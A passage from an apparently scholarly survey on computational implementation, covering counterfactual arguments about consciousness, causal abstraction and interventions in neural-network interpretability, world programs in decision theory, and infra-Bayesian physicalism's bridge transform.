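| Backup program | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| First line replaced by p := 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Second line also replaced by q := 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Replay program | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The first replacement already produces a different program, because p no longer depends on req, and the table shows what changes at each later step. The replacements therefore don't create a paradox about implementation. They are puzzling only if we think that something produced by the run, such as an experience, can't change while the activity stays the same.

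Bishop's and Maudlin's arguments challenge the combination of the counterfactual requirement with a computational theory of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes the tension as one between computation, which depends on what could have happened, and consciousness, which presumably depends only on what does happen. Neither argument shows that a rock implements the backup program. Bishop claims only that any open system reproduces a program's trace for a limited time, and Maudlin uses the counterfactual requirement as a premise, since otherwise Olympia would already be computing without the copies of Klara.

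One reply is that consciousness may also depend on what could have happened. Chalmers thinks that a system able to work in only one way would be a wind-up toy, not a mind, though he says that Maudlin's argument needs its own full discussion. Campero and colleagues point out that an inactive element can carry information, as an artificial neuron does when it doesn't fire. The idle backup is a similar case, because the last line reads q = 0. The reply is less convincing for an instruction that the machine never reaches. Campero and colleagues also report the view that anyone who thinks unrealised possibilities affect experience must explain how.

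Chalmers objected that the final robot in Bishop's argument, unlike the original, doesn't respond to its input. Bishop replies with a robot whose camera link is broken, so its image memory always contains a red square. This robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs as before, and Bishop thinks its experience would be the same. However, its program would still respond if we changed the image memory, whereas the clockwork robot's wouldn't. Breaking the camera link is like fixing req at 1 while keeping the line p := req. Chalmers similarly says that the brains of people who have lost all their senses would still respond to stimulation further inside.

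Others argue that Maudlin misunderstood what computation requires. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input must be an active cause of the computation, and that in Olympia it isn't. This seems right for the plain replay program, which never reads req. It is less clear for the version with the added instructions, which reads req before selecting what to write. Hardcastle argues that Maudlin is wrong about the difference between an algorithm and actual computations.

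Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, changes the account of implementation instead. He proposes that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material, so a machine doesn't need extra structure that it never uses. This needn't bring back Putnam's result, because counterfactuals still matter. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, so the relevant counterfactuals concern how the working material would respond rather than what idle machinery beside it would do.

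## Is matching behaviour under intervention enough for implementation?

A device that only replays a program's trace doesn't implement the program, because it responds differently to interventions. Geiger and colleagues base their definition of implementation on the requirement that a device respond to interventions as the program does. Their definition lets us re-describe the device's states before we compare it with the program, and what counts as an implementation depends heavily on which re-descriptions we allow.

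The main example is a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the two objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Psychologists have used this task to study abstract thought in infants and animals. A1 and A2 stand for the first pair, and A3 and A4 for the second. XNOR outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal.

```
B1 := A1 XNOR A2
B2 := A3 XNOR A4
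C  := B1 XNOR B2
```

We can call this circuit M. If a child or a machine solves the task, we might suspect that it is running M, with one internal state for each comparison. We want to know what would make that suspicion correct.

### Two routes to the same result

Let L be a detailed causal model of the system and H a coarser model of the computation. To compare them we need two maps. The first, τ, takes states of L to states of H. The second, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

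τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Run(Lᵢ) is the state that L ends in after intervention i. On the left, we intervene on L, run it and translate the final state into a state of H. On the right, we translate the intervention and run H under it. The two results must be the same. If we include the intervention that changes nothing, L and H must also agree on ordinary runs.

Both maps must also be *surjective*, so that every state of the computation H corresponds to at least one state of the system L, and every permitted intervention on H corresponds to at least one on L. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the condition on states as essential to any kind of abstraction.

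*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation doesn't specify where in L to find each variable of H. A *constructive abstraction* specifies this by matching each variable of H to its own group of variables in L. The groups don't overlap, and some of L's variables may belong to none of them. Each group has its own map, which turns the values in that group into a value of the matching H variable.

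A small neural network shows how this works. A neural network consists of layers of units, each computing a number from the layer before. Suppose two units in the first layer compute max(0, A1 − A2) and max(0, A2 − A1). If A1 and A2 are equal, both units are 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. We can group these units into one variable, B1, which is 1 when A1 and A2 are equal. Two more units do the same for A3 and A4.

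Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two. The later layers can compute max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). This is 0 if p and q are equal and 0.01 if only one of them is 1, so we let C be 1 when the output is 0. To set B1 to 0, we set its two units to 1 and 0, and the network then gives the same answer as M.

The maps don't have to cover every state. No input sets both of the first two units to 1. If we set them that way, the units would be equal, but p would be 2 and the network would behave as if A1 and A2 differed. We can leave that state out of the map for B1.

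### A circuit that never makes the second comparison

Grouping is not always enough, because a system may store the same information in a different form. Geiger and colleagues therefore also allow translations, which are one-to-one re-descriptions like the change from u and v to u and w in an earlier program. They illustrate this with a second circuit, M*.

```
D1 := A1 XNOR A2
D2 := (A1 XNOR A2) XNOR (A3 XNOR A4)
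C  := D2
```

M* computes the same output as M, but it has no variable for the second comparison. It computes D2 directly from all four inputs, and nothing reads D1.

Even so, we can translate its states into those of M. We let B1 = D1 and B2 = D1 XNOR D2, and leave the inputs and C as they are. We can also translate back, because D2 = B1 XNOR B2. On every input, the translated values match those that M would compute.

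Now suppose we want to set B1 to 0. In M, this leaves B2 as A3 XNOR A4. In M*, we have to set D1 to 0 and also change D2 so that D1 XNOR D2 still equals A3 XNOR A4. With D1 at 0, D1 XNOR D2 is the opposite of D2, so D2 must be the opposite of A3 XNOR A4, which is A3 XOR A4. (One version of the paper instead prints D1 := 1 and D2 := A3 XNOR A4 for this case, but those replacements set B1 to 1.)

The table follows M* when all four inputs are 1. The last two columns translate its states into M's variables.

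| Change to M* | D1 | D2 | C | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 := 0 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 := 0 and D2 := A3 XOR A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is what M gives under do(B1 = 0). Setting D1 alone doesn't work, because it also changes B2 and leaves the output at 1.

For a single input, we could get the same result by setting D1 and D2 to constants. To match M on every input, we have to replace the function for D2 with another function.

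| Intervention on M | Replacement in M* |
|---|---|
| B1 := 0 | D1 := 0, D2 := A3 XOR A4 |
| B1 := 1 | D1 := 1, D2 := A3 XNOR A4 |
| B2 := 0 | D2 := A1 XOR A2 |
| B2 := 1 | D2 := A1 XNOR A2 |
| B1 := 0 and B2 := 1 | D1 := 0, D2 := 0 |

Settings of the inputs or of C stay the same in both circuits. But we can't combine the first four rows by applying one after the other. If we set B2 to 1 and then applied the first row as written, D2 would become A3 XOR A4, which would undo the setting of B2. The operation that sets B1 must therefore preserve B2's current rule. If B2 is already fixed at 1, the operation makes D2 the constant 0. With operations defined this way, we can set B1 and B2 in either order and get the same result.

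Geiger and colleagues combine the two steps. On their account, a system implements a computation if we can translate the system's model so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of the result. They call this *abstraction under translation*, and whether it holds depends on which translations are permitted. If the translation above is permitted, M* implements M.

Many people would deny that M* implements the algorithm. M* makes the first comparison but never uses the result, and it never makes the second comparison separately. But M* passes the test that the replay program failed, because for every intervention on M there is an operation on M* with the corresponding result.

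### Every suitable network implements every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow every translation, any neural network that meets the five assumptions below implements any algorithm for the task it solves.

- We could list all the possible inputs one after another, as we could with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
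- In every layer, there are states that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual kind of language model, before training starts. Their proof treats the units' values as exact real numbers and ignores rounding.

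A small case shows the idea of the main proof. Suppose a network solves M's task and has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with three real-valued units. There are 16 possible inputs, numbered from 1 (0000) to 16 (1111), and each produces a different hidden state. Our translation rewrites the hidden state for input k as (k, k, k). The first number stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is spare. To read B1, we take the first number, k, and check whether the first two digits of input k are equal.

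This gives the right values on ordinary runs, whatever the network does internally. An interchange intervention copies in a value from a run on another input. Suppose we run the network on 1111 and copy in B1 from a run on 0111, where the first pair differs. The hidden state becomes (8, 16, 16). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which values of the three units it describes. M outputs 0 when B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so we let (8, 16, 16) describe some hidden state that no input produces and for which the network outputs 0.

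Ordinary runs produce only 16 of the 16³ = 4,096 combinations. For each of the other 4,080, we choose a different unused state that produces the output M requires. The translation remains one-to-one, and the network matches M under every interchange intervention on B1 and B2.

The full proof works through the network layer by layer. The inputs are countable, meaning they can be listed one by one, so interchange interventions can produce only countably many combinations. The real numbers are uncountable, which leaves enough unused states for every combination. The theorem also covers repeated interchange interventions, but not interventions that set arbitrary values.

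In this construction, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. The translation is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's results under intervention. We could write a different table for a different algorithm without changing the network. The result resembles Putnam's fallback conclusion, that any system with the right behaviour has the right internal organisation, but it holds even under the counterfactual requirement that was meant to rebut him.

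The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary programs, because a digital machine has finitely many states. A program with two one-bit variables has only four states, too few for thousands of extra entries. But the same construction would work on any machine that has enough unused states with the right outputs, and a machine with a large memory may have enough.

### What untrained networks can match

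The proof only shows that suitable translations exist. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find them. To train a translation, their method runs a network on two inputs and translates both hidden states. It copies the part meant to represent one of the algorithm's variables from one translated state to the other, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the translation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The score is the share of these interventions after which the two outputs match.

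The first experiment used a small network trained on M's task, with lists of numbers in place of the objects. The network answered more than 99% of ordinary cases correctly. With linear translations, which can mix the units' values only by adding and scaling them, the match with M was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a more flexible, non-linear translation, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the two comparisons seemed harder to find in the third layer only when the translation had to be linear. Flexible translations also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random connections.

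A second test used Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. But the non-linear translations matched the algorithm to all four, and they scored 100% on untrained models.

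The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to show some ability to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training. The most flexible translation scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, so their score followed the model's ability much more closely.

A model with random connections hasn't learned to identify who gave a mango to whom, so the translation must have learned the task itself. These models don't implement the algorithm even under the most permissive definition, because their outputs are wrong without intervention. We can rule them out by checking those outputs, but that check won't show which of several algorithms a model uses if it does solve the task.

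The translations were sometimes hard to find. Another proposed algorithm for the first task copies the whole first object into an intermediate variable. All the translations scored about 50% on it, roughly what guessing would give for a yes-or-no answer, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were not flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard the required translations were to learn. They were hard to learn for this algorithm, but the results for the others show that we can't rely on this difficulty to rule out bad translations.

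### Could we allow only some translations?

The strictest response allows no translations, so each variable of the computation needs its own group of physical variables. This is close to Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. The restriction excludes M* and blocks the theorem, and once we have chosen the system's variables, it refers only to the system's causal structure. But it also excludes cases that look like genuine implementation. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for M's task found no grouping of units that matched M, although a rotation was enough to reveal the match.

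Rotating two units with values x and y might give the variables (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If we set the first variable to 0 and leave the second unchanged, the units become (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, so each new value depends on both old ones. As in M*, setting one translated variable means replacing functions, not just writing constants. A rule that excludes M* by forbidding the replacement of functions would therefore exclude rotations too.

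#### Linear translations

Most researchers who study neural networks in this way allow only rotations or other linear translations. The causal reason is that a unit typically starts by computing a weighted sum of the units before it, so later layers can easily read information that a weighted sum can extract. If a translation needs a much more complicated calculation to find a variable, the network may have no way to use that variable.

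Whether a network stores a variable linearly is an empirical question. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its magnitude to store the symbol's position. They knew of no confirmed non-linear example in a large pretrained language model. The restriction to linear translations is therefore a hypothesis about one kind of system, and it would have to be defended separately for brains or ordinary software.

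Linear translations can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one unit to a language model. The unit records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but no other unit reads it. A separate direction (a particular mixture of the model's units) controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear translation can join the two into one variable. When we copy that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb changes from "is" to "are". It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, although adding the unit did not change the model's ordinary behaviour.

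They call such a variable a *parasite feature* and prove that it can arise whenever three conditions hold. One direction in the model must separate the inputs into two classes, another must control the output, and the classes must be far enough apart relative to the spread within each. The two directions don't have to be connected in the model's own computation. Under stricter conditions, a parasite feature can arise even if we allow only rotations.

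The problem also occurs in trained models. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. A benchmark included the hypothesis that such a model might use a variable for carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches using rotations had failed to find this variable. Sutter and colleagues then allowed a rotation followed by a linear change to only two of the resulting coordinates, and the interventions worked well.

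They had two reasons to think the match was false. First, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. When they applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, which the model does handle, the corresponding directions could align. Second, removing both coordinates from the model only lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1% on average. They acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts, so the second result is strong evidence but not proof. The model could also represent the carry in some non-linear way.

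#### What the system normally uses

These checks suggest a better restriction than linearity. We could require that the system normally use the connection the translation relies on. This requirement comes from causal structure, since we can test it with further interventions. M* would seem to fail it, because nothing reads D1, and the translation lets D1 affect the output only by changing D2 along with it.

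Stating the restriction precisely is harder. Sutter and colleagues say that a parasite feature joins two "causally independent" directions, but they don't define that term formally. They offer two conditions that should usually be enough for independence. One is that moving along the first direction doesn't change where the second one switches the output, which is a fact about the model. The other is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number in English, which we know are unrelated from our knowledge of English rather than from the model's causal structure.

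Their tests wouldn't clearly exclude M* either. If we removed both D1 and D2, the circuit would lose its output, so M* would pass the test that the carry variable failed. D1 and D2 also aren't independent, since both are computed from A1 and A2.

Not everyone accepts the restriction, as an earlier dispute about similar cases shows. Some researchers argued that an intervention is misleading if it relies on a direction with no effect on the output. Others replied that a genuine variable may well lie partly along such a direction, so relying on one doesn't make an intervention wrong.

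#### Simple translations

The table in the proof of the triviality theorem is very complicated, so we might prefer simple translations. The experiments give this some support. As the language model learned its task, simpler translations became enough to match it to the algorithm. If we measured how complicated the simplest working translation is, we might be able to tell a trained model from an untrained one.

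But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. They compare this to an older debate about *probes*, small programs that researchers train to read information from a network's units. A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

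Requiring the translation to be simple doesn't separate M from M* either. The translation between them changes one variable, with a single XNOR. A limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude almost every other translation of digital circuits. Any limit also needs a measure of complexity, and neither circuit's causal structure determines one.

#### Real representations

Another proposal is to permit only operations on parts of the system that represent something. Geiger and colleagues discuss three criteria for a part to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In M, B2 meets all three. It normally shows whether the second pair matches, C depends on it, and if we set it to 0 when the pair matches, the circuit wrongly treats the pair as not matching.

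In M*, no single bit corresponds to B2. Even if we take D1 and D2 together, changing B2 on every input requires replacing a function. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whatever represents a variable in such a system may be quite abstract, and that we may have to identify it by the operations that would put the system into the right condition.

Using what a system's parts represent to decide which algorithm it implements can be circular. If a part represents something because of its causal role, we need to know the algorithm before we can identify that role. If representation depends on something else, such as what the system evolved or learned to do, it could narrow the choice of algorithm, but the restriction would then come from outside the system's present causal structure. A proposal to allow only "natural" groupings of states also relies on a restriction from outside that structure.

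Ma and Kanai try to derive a restriction from the system itself. They think its dynamics can determine the right level of detail, and they mention measures such as *effective information*, which is higher when interventions on a system's present state lead to more distinguishable later states.

Such a measure does come from causal structure. But Ma and Kanai say it works only after a disciplined choice of variables, and the triviality theorem is about that choice. They count variables as bad if they lead to false predictions. This test can't rule out the translations in the theorem, because they correctly predict the result of every intervention the theorem covers.

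### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem and keep their definition. They are inclined to count abstraction under translation as implementation whatever translations we allow, because it always provides a way to control the system. If M* implements M, we know exactly which operation on M* sets B1, and we can set B1 without disturbing B2. This control is enough for someone who thinks that causal explanation is about manipulation and "what if" questions. They also suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for finding the operations that control a network according to any algorithm we like.

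They explain the feeling that M* doesn't really implement M as a judgement about explanation. If we cared about only one device at one moment, and had a complete list of its inputs and outputs, they think we could hardly ask for more than this kind of control. But we usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further learning. A claim about implementation is a good explanation if it helps us make those predictions.

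For example, suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she runs M. We would then expect her to handle a pair of arrows pointing up or down, once she can tell the two directions apart. The new pair should give B2 the right value, and the rest of the algorithm should work as before. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned, or at least about how general it was.

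Some evidence from neural networks supports this approach. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible translations did well on new sentences with familiar names but scored low on names that had not appeared in training. We can learn little about how a model handles names from a translation that works only for the names it was trained on.

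Requiring a translation to generalise can't by itself undo the theorem, which already covers every input on the list. In principle, some translation matches the wrong algorithm perfectly for all possible names. The test on new names works because a computer has to learn its translation from a limited sample, and a translation that amounts to a lookup table is hard to complete from a sample. So although generalisation concerns what the system would do on other inputs, the test checks how we found the match and isn't a restriction that follows from causal structure. To predict what happens after further learning, we would also need to know how the system learns, which a model of its present behaviour doesn't include. Someone also has to decide which new inputs count as the same task.

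Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on translations to differ between brains and machines and from task to task. That is a reasonable position on explanation, but it makes their definition of implementation very weak. With no limit on translations, saying that a network implements M adds almost nothing to saying that it solves the task and is large enough. The same claim could be false if we allow only rotations, and it was largely false for the third layer of the small network.

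## Which computations does a deterministic model of the world contain?

Someone can test a device or a brain from outside. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, the system is often the whole world, so nobody can test it from outside. A *world program* is a deterministic program whose output we take as a hypothesis about the world's entire history. We can ask which computations a world program contains, and in particular whether it contains an agent's own computation.

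To make a choice, an agent may need to know which computations its model of the world contains. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats an agent as a program S that must return an output for each input. The agent considers a program P that might be the universe, finds the places where P runs S on the present input, and works out what the rest of P would do for each output S could return.

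```
balance := 100
if coin = heads and S(heads) = pay:           balance := balance - 100
if coin = tails and Predict(S, heads) = pay:  balance := balance + 10000
```

After heads, someone asks the agent for $100. After tails, the agent receives $10,000 if a predictor calculates that it would have paid after heads. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends with $100. An agent that looked only for direct calls to S would find just one, on the heads line, where paying loses money. To see why it should pay, it must notice that the predictor's result also depends on S.

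### Why ordinary dependence is empty

We usually judge whether two things are connected by checking whether they vary together. A world program prints one fixed string, so its history doesn't vary. The output of S on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 9 = 63, so it doesn't vary either. If we are certain of both, they are statistically independent of each other and of everything else.

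Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) discusses world programs that take no input, so their text alone determines their output. Treating each call to the agent's program as an input doesn't work in general, because we could replace each call with the agent's code, and then nothing in the text would identify the agent's choice. The world may also contain a predictor whose code looks nothing like the agent's but always returns the same output.

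Ordinary logic doesn't supply the missing connection. When S returns 1, the statement "if S returns 0, the history is blank" is true, because any conditional with a false "if" part is true in ordinary logic. The statement is still true if any other history replaces the blank one.

Nesov avoids this problem by relying on the agent's ignorance. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Before deciding, the agent can prove that the world program returns 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. It can't yet prove which of these actions it won't take, so it can't derive contradictory results from the false assumption that it takes that action. One safeguard suggested in the discussion of the post is for the agent to perform any action it proves it won't perform, so that sound reasoning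 can never rule an action out.

This gives the agent a way to decide, but the dependence exists only relative to what the agent can prove. An observer who had already run S could prove every conditional whose first half is false, and so would find no dependence.

### Overriding a state of the world

We can avoid relying on ignorance by intervening on the world program's intermediate states, as we would to test a device. The world contains a computation if some of its variables at particular moments match the computation's variables, and overriding them affects later states as the computation prescribes. This applies Icard's idea of intervening on programs to a program that represents a whole world. The application and the examples below do not come from a published source.

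Nobody inside the world could make these changes, because whatever the inhabitants do is already part of its history. Campbell and Yang have a similar problem with the solar system, and imagine God's hand moving the planets. They add that a laptop would have the same dispositions on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press its keys. We can work out the effect of a change to a world program from its code, so nobody has to make the change.

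An *elementary cellular automaton* is a convenient miniature world made of a ring of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Campbell and Yang give the table of new values for one such automaton, called rule 110.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
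| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 sets a cell's new value to centre OR right if its left neighbour is 0, and to centre XOR right if its left neighbour is 1. The rule is Turing complete, so with enough cells and a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Suppose a world of six cells starts as 000100 at time 0, and its next three rows are 001100, 011100 and 110100. We want to know whether this world runs the last line of the backup program, `out := p OR q`, between times 2 and 3. Let p and q be cells 2 and 3 at time 2, and let out be cell 2 at time 3. In the actual history all three are 1, which fits `p AND q` as well as `p OR q`.

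| p | q | Row at time 2 | Row at time 3 | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 011100 (actual) | 110100 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 001100 | 011100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 000100 | 001100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 010100 | 111100 | 1 |

Cell 2 responds exactly as OR should, but only because cell 1 is 0. If cell 1 had been 1, the same cells would have computed XOR.

The row 010100 contains the block 01010, which rule 110 can never produce. The middle 0 of that block could only have come from 111, 100 or 000, the three patterns for which the table gives 0.

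- If the middle 0 came from 111, the 1 on its left must have come from 011. The first 0 would then have come from 001 or 101, but both of those give 1.
- If it came from 100 or 000, the 1 on its right must have come from 001. The last 0 would then have come from 010 or 011, but both of those give 1.

A state with no possible predecessor is called a *Garden of Eden* state, because it can occur only at the beginning of a history. We could exclude overrides that produce such a state. But if we allowed only rows from the actual history, we would lose the last row of the table, and the other three would fit `out := q` just as well as `out := p OR q`.

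If we allowed only rows that rule 110 can produce, we would lose the third line too. A cell becomes 0 only if it equals its right neighbour, so the five zeros in 000100 would require all six earlier cells to be equal. But a ring of equal cells becomes all 0. No row can therefore produce 000100, the world's starting row, which makes it a Garden of Eden state.

Sometimes we can avoid the problem by changing another cell too. If we also set cell 5 to 1, the row becomes 010110, which rule 110 produces from 110011. Cell 5 doesn't affect cell 2 at the next step, so out is still 1. But we know this extra change is harmless only because we know the rule.

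There is still a reason to be suspicious of unreachable states. A longer rule could agree with rule 110 except that it changes the first 1 in a block 01010 to 0. From any starting row without that block, both rules give the same history forever, because rule 110 never creates the block. But under the last override in the table, the longer rule makes out 0, so the world with that rule runs `out := q` instead of `out := p OR q`. The override shows a real difference between the two laws, but that difference never affects what happens in either world.

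### Two programs with one history

The same problem arises without unreachable states. The following world program computes the backup program's steps and prints them.

```
req := 1
p   := req
q   := req AND NOT p
out := p OR q
print req, p, q, out
```

Another world program stores the history in a table and prints it.

```
t := [1, 1, 0, 1]
print t[1], t[2], t[3], t[4]
```

Both programs print 1101, so they predict the same observations, but they respond differently if we override the values for p and q, or the table entries in the same positions.

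| Override | Computing program prints | Table program prints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1101 | 1101 |
| Second value set to 0 | 1011 | 1001 |
| Second and third values set to 0 | 1000 | 1001 |

Only the first program contains the backup computation. The second works like the replay program, but its stored history covers a whole world, so no engineer can intervene from outside to reveal the replay. If an inhabitant of this world cut the power to the main payment service, the cut and its result would be part of the history, and any program that correctly predicted the history would have to print both. So no experiment inside the world can distinguish a program that computes the history from one that stores it.

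The answer therefore depends on the code, not on the predicted history. Someone who uses world programs only to make predictions has no reason to care which code is right. Dai's agent might have a reason, because its preferences are about how programs execute and not only what they output.

### Weighting programs by length

One way to choose between programs that predict the same history is to prefer shorter ones. A standard scheme gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

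Suppose the history contains 1,000 four-bit payment records, and one bit of each is an unpredictable request. A program with the backup's rules can store those 1,000 bits and compute the other 3,000. A program that stores the whole history in a table needs 4,000 bits. If we ignore the short instructions in each program, the table program gets about 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the program with the rules.

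However, a third program can store the same requests and print `req, req, 0, req` for each. Its output is always correct if the main service never fails, and it is shorter than the program with the backup. If it is 20 bits shorter, it gets 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. Weighting programs by length therefore favours a world without the backup, because the backup never had to act.

The objection is weaker for a world with general laws. If the backup service is made of the same matter as everything else, a short set of laws may already determine how it would respond. A program that removed this response would need extra bits to specify an exception to those laws. The longer version of rule 110 also needs extra bits, because it must describe a block that never appears.

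However, a program's length depends on the programming language. A general-purpose language can imitate another with a translator of fixed length. That length hardly matters for a long history, but it could easily exceed the 20 bits that led us to reject the backup. Length also doesn't determine how to match a program's variables to those of a computation. Given the triviality theorem for networks, a large world with many unused states may match far too many computations unless we restrict the translations.

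We could also add code to the table program that runs the backup program and discards the results. Intervening on the added code would show that this world contains the computation, although nothing in the world's history depends on it. The extra code lowers the program's weight, but we would still have to decide whether a discarded computation should count.

Finally, the weights give us a probability instead of a yes or no. If programs that contain the computation have three-quarters of the weight, we can be 75% confident that the world runs it, but this doesn't explain what makes that true or false.

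### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* starts from beliefs instead of code. In this theory, roughly, the world runs a computation if the world's physical state reveals the computation's result.

A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program on a finite list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them are mathematically false, but someone who hasn't run the programs may not know which. Φ is the set of possible physical states, each of which may be a whole history. A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe in Γ and x is a physical state in Φ.

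The theory adds a set α of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives 63 as the result of 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer. In intermediate cases, the physical facts narrow down a program's output without fixing it.

A belief here is a set of weightings, not a single probability distribution. The weights in each weighting add up to at most 1. The set is closed, includes every mixture of its members, and includes any weighting we get by lowering a member's weights. An agent judges each option by its worst expected loss across the set. If the agent has no idea whether a program returns 0 or 1, the set can include every way of dividing the weight between the two outputs.

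The *bridge transform* turns the hypothesis Θ into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A weighting θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions.

1. It gives positive weight only to triples where y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, if we replace each y with s(y), discard the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α, the resulting weighting on pairs belongs to Θ.

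The second condition is a substitution test. If the physical facts don't rule out another output, the hypothesis should allow us to substitute that output without changing the physical state.

### A program and a lamp

Suppose the list contains one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. We have no probabilities for the program's output.

First, let the lamp be on exactly when the output is 1. The triple (1, {0, 1}, on) would mean that the output is 1 but the physical facts leave both outputs open. Replacing 1 with 0 gives the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis rules out, so this triple gets no weight. The triple (1, {1}, on) passes because the same replacement takes the output outside α = {1} and we discard the result, so the world runs the program.

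Now suppose the lamp is on regardless of what the program returns. The pair (0, on) is then allowed, so (1, {0, 1}, on) passes, and the program might not be running. But (1, {1}, on) also passes, for the same reason as before. We can use the bridge transform to establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't.

The connection between the output and the lamp may also be partial. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. Among the cases in which both outputs remain possible, let a be the weight of those with the lamp on and b the weight of those with it off.

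- If we replace every output with 1, the hypothesis requires a ≤ 0.9 and b ≤ 0.1.
- If we replace every output with 0, it requires a ≤ 0.3 and b ≤ 0.7.

So a can be at most 0.3 and b at most 0.1, and the program fails to run with probability at most 0.4. In general, this maximum is 1 minus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions over physical states. With only two physical states, that distance is the difference between the two probabilities that the lamp is on, which here is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

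### Why probabilities are not enough

Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilistic hypotheses, the bridge transform implies, more or less, that all programs are always running. To see why from the definition, suppose the lamp is always on and we now give each output a probability of ½. Let w be the weight of the cases that leave both outputs open, and w₀ and w₁ the weights of the cases that leave only 0 or only 1 open.

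If we replace every output with 1, we keep w and w₁ and discard w₀. The hypothesis gives (1, on) a weight of only ½, so w + w₁ ≤ ½. Replacing every output with 0 gives w + w₀ ≤ ½. Adding these together, we get

2w + w₀ + w₁ ≤ 1.

The weights form a full probability distribution only if w + w₀ + w₁ = 1, and a full distribution can pass the test only if w = 0. So the program is running in every full distribution that passes, although the lamp ignores its output.

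The theory therefore needs uncertainty without probabilities, often called *Knightian uncertainty*. If the belief includes every division of weight between the outputs, we can move all the weight to 0 or to 1 and stay within the belief. Then w can equal 1, which allows the program not to run.

### The monotonicity problem

The original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so whenever it allows a triple (y, α, x), it also allows every triple with a smaller α that still contains y. The rationale is that a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on further computations.

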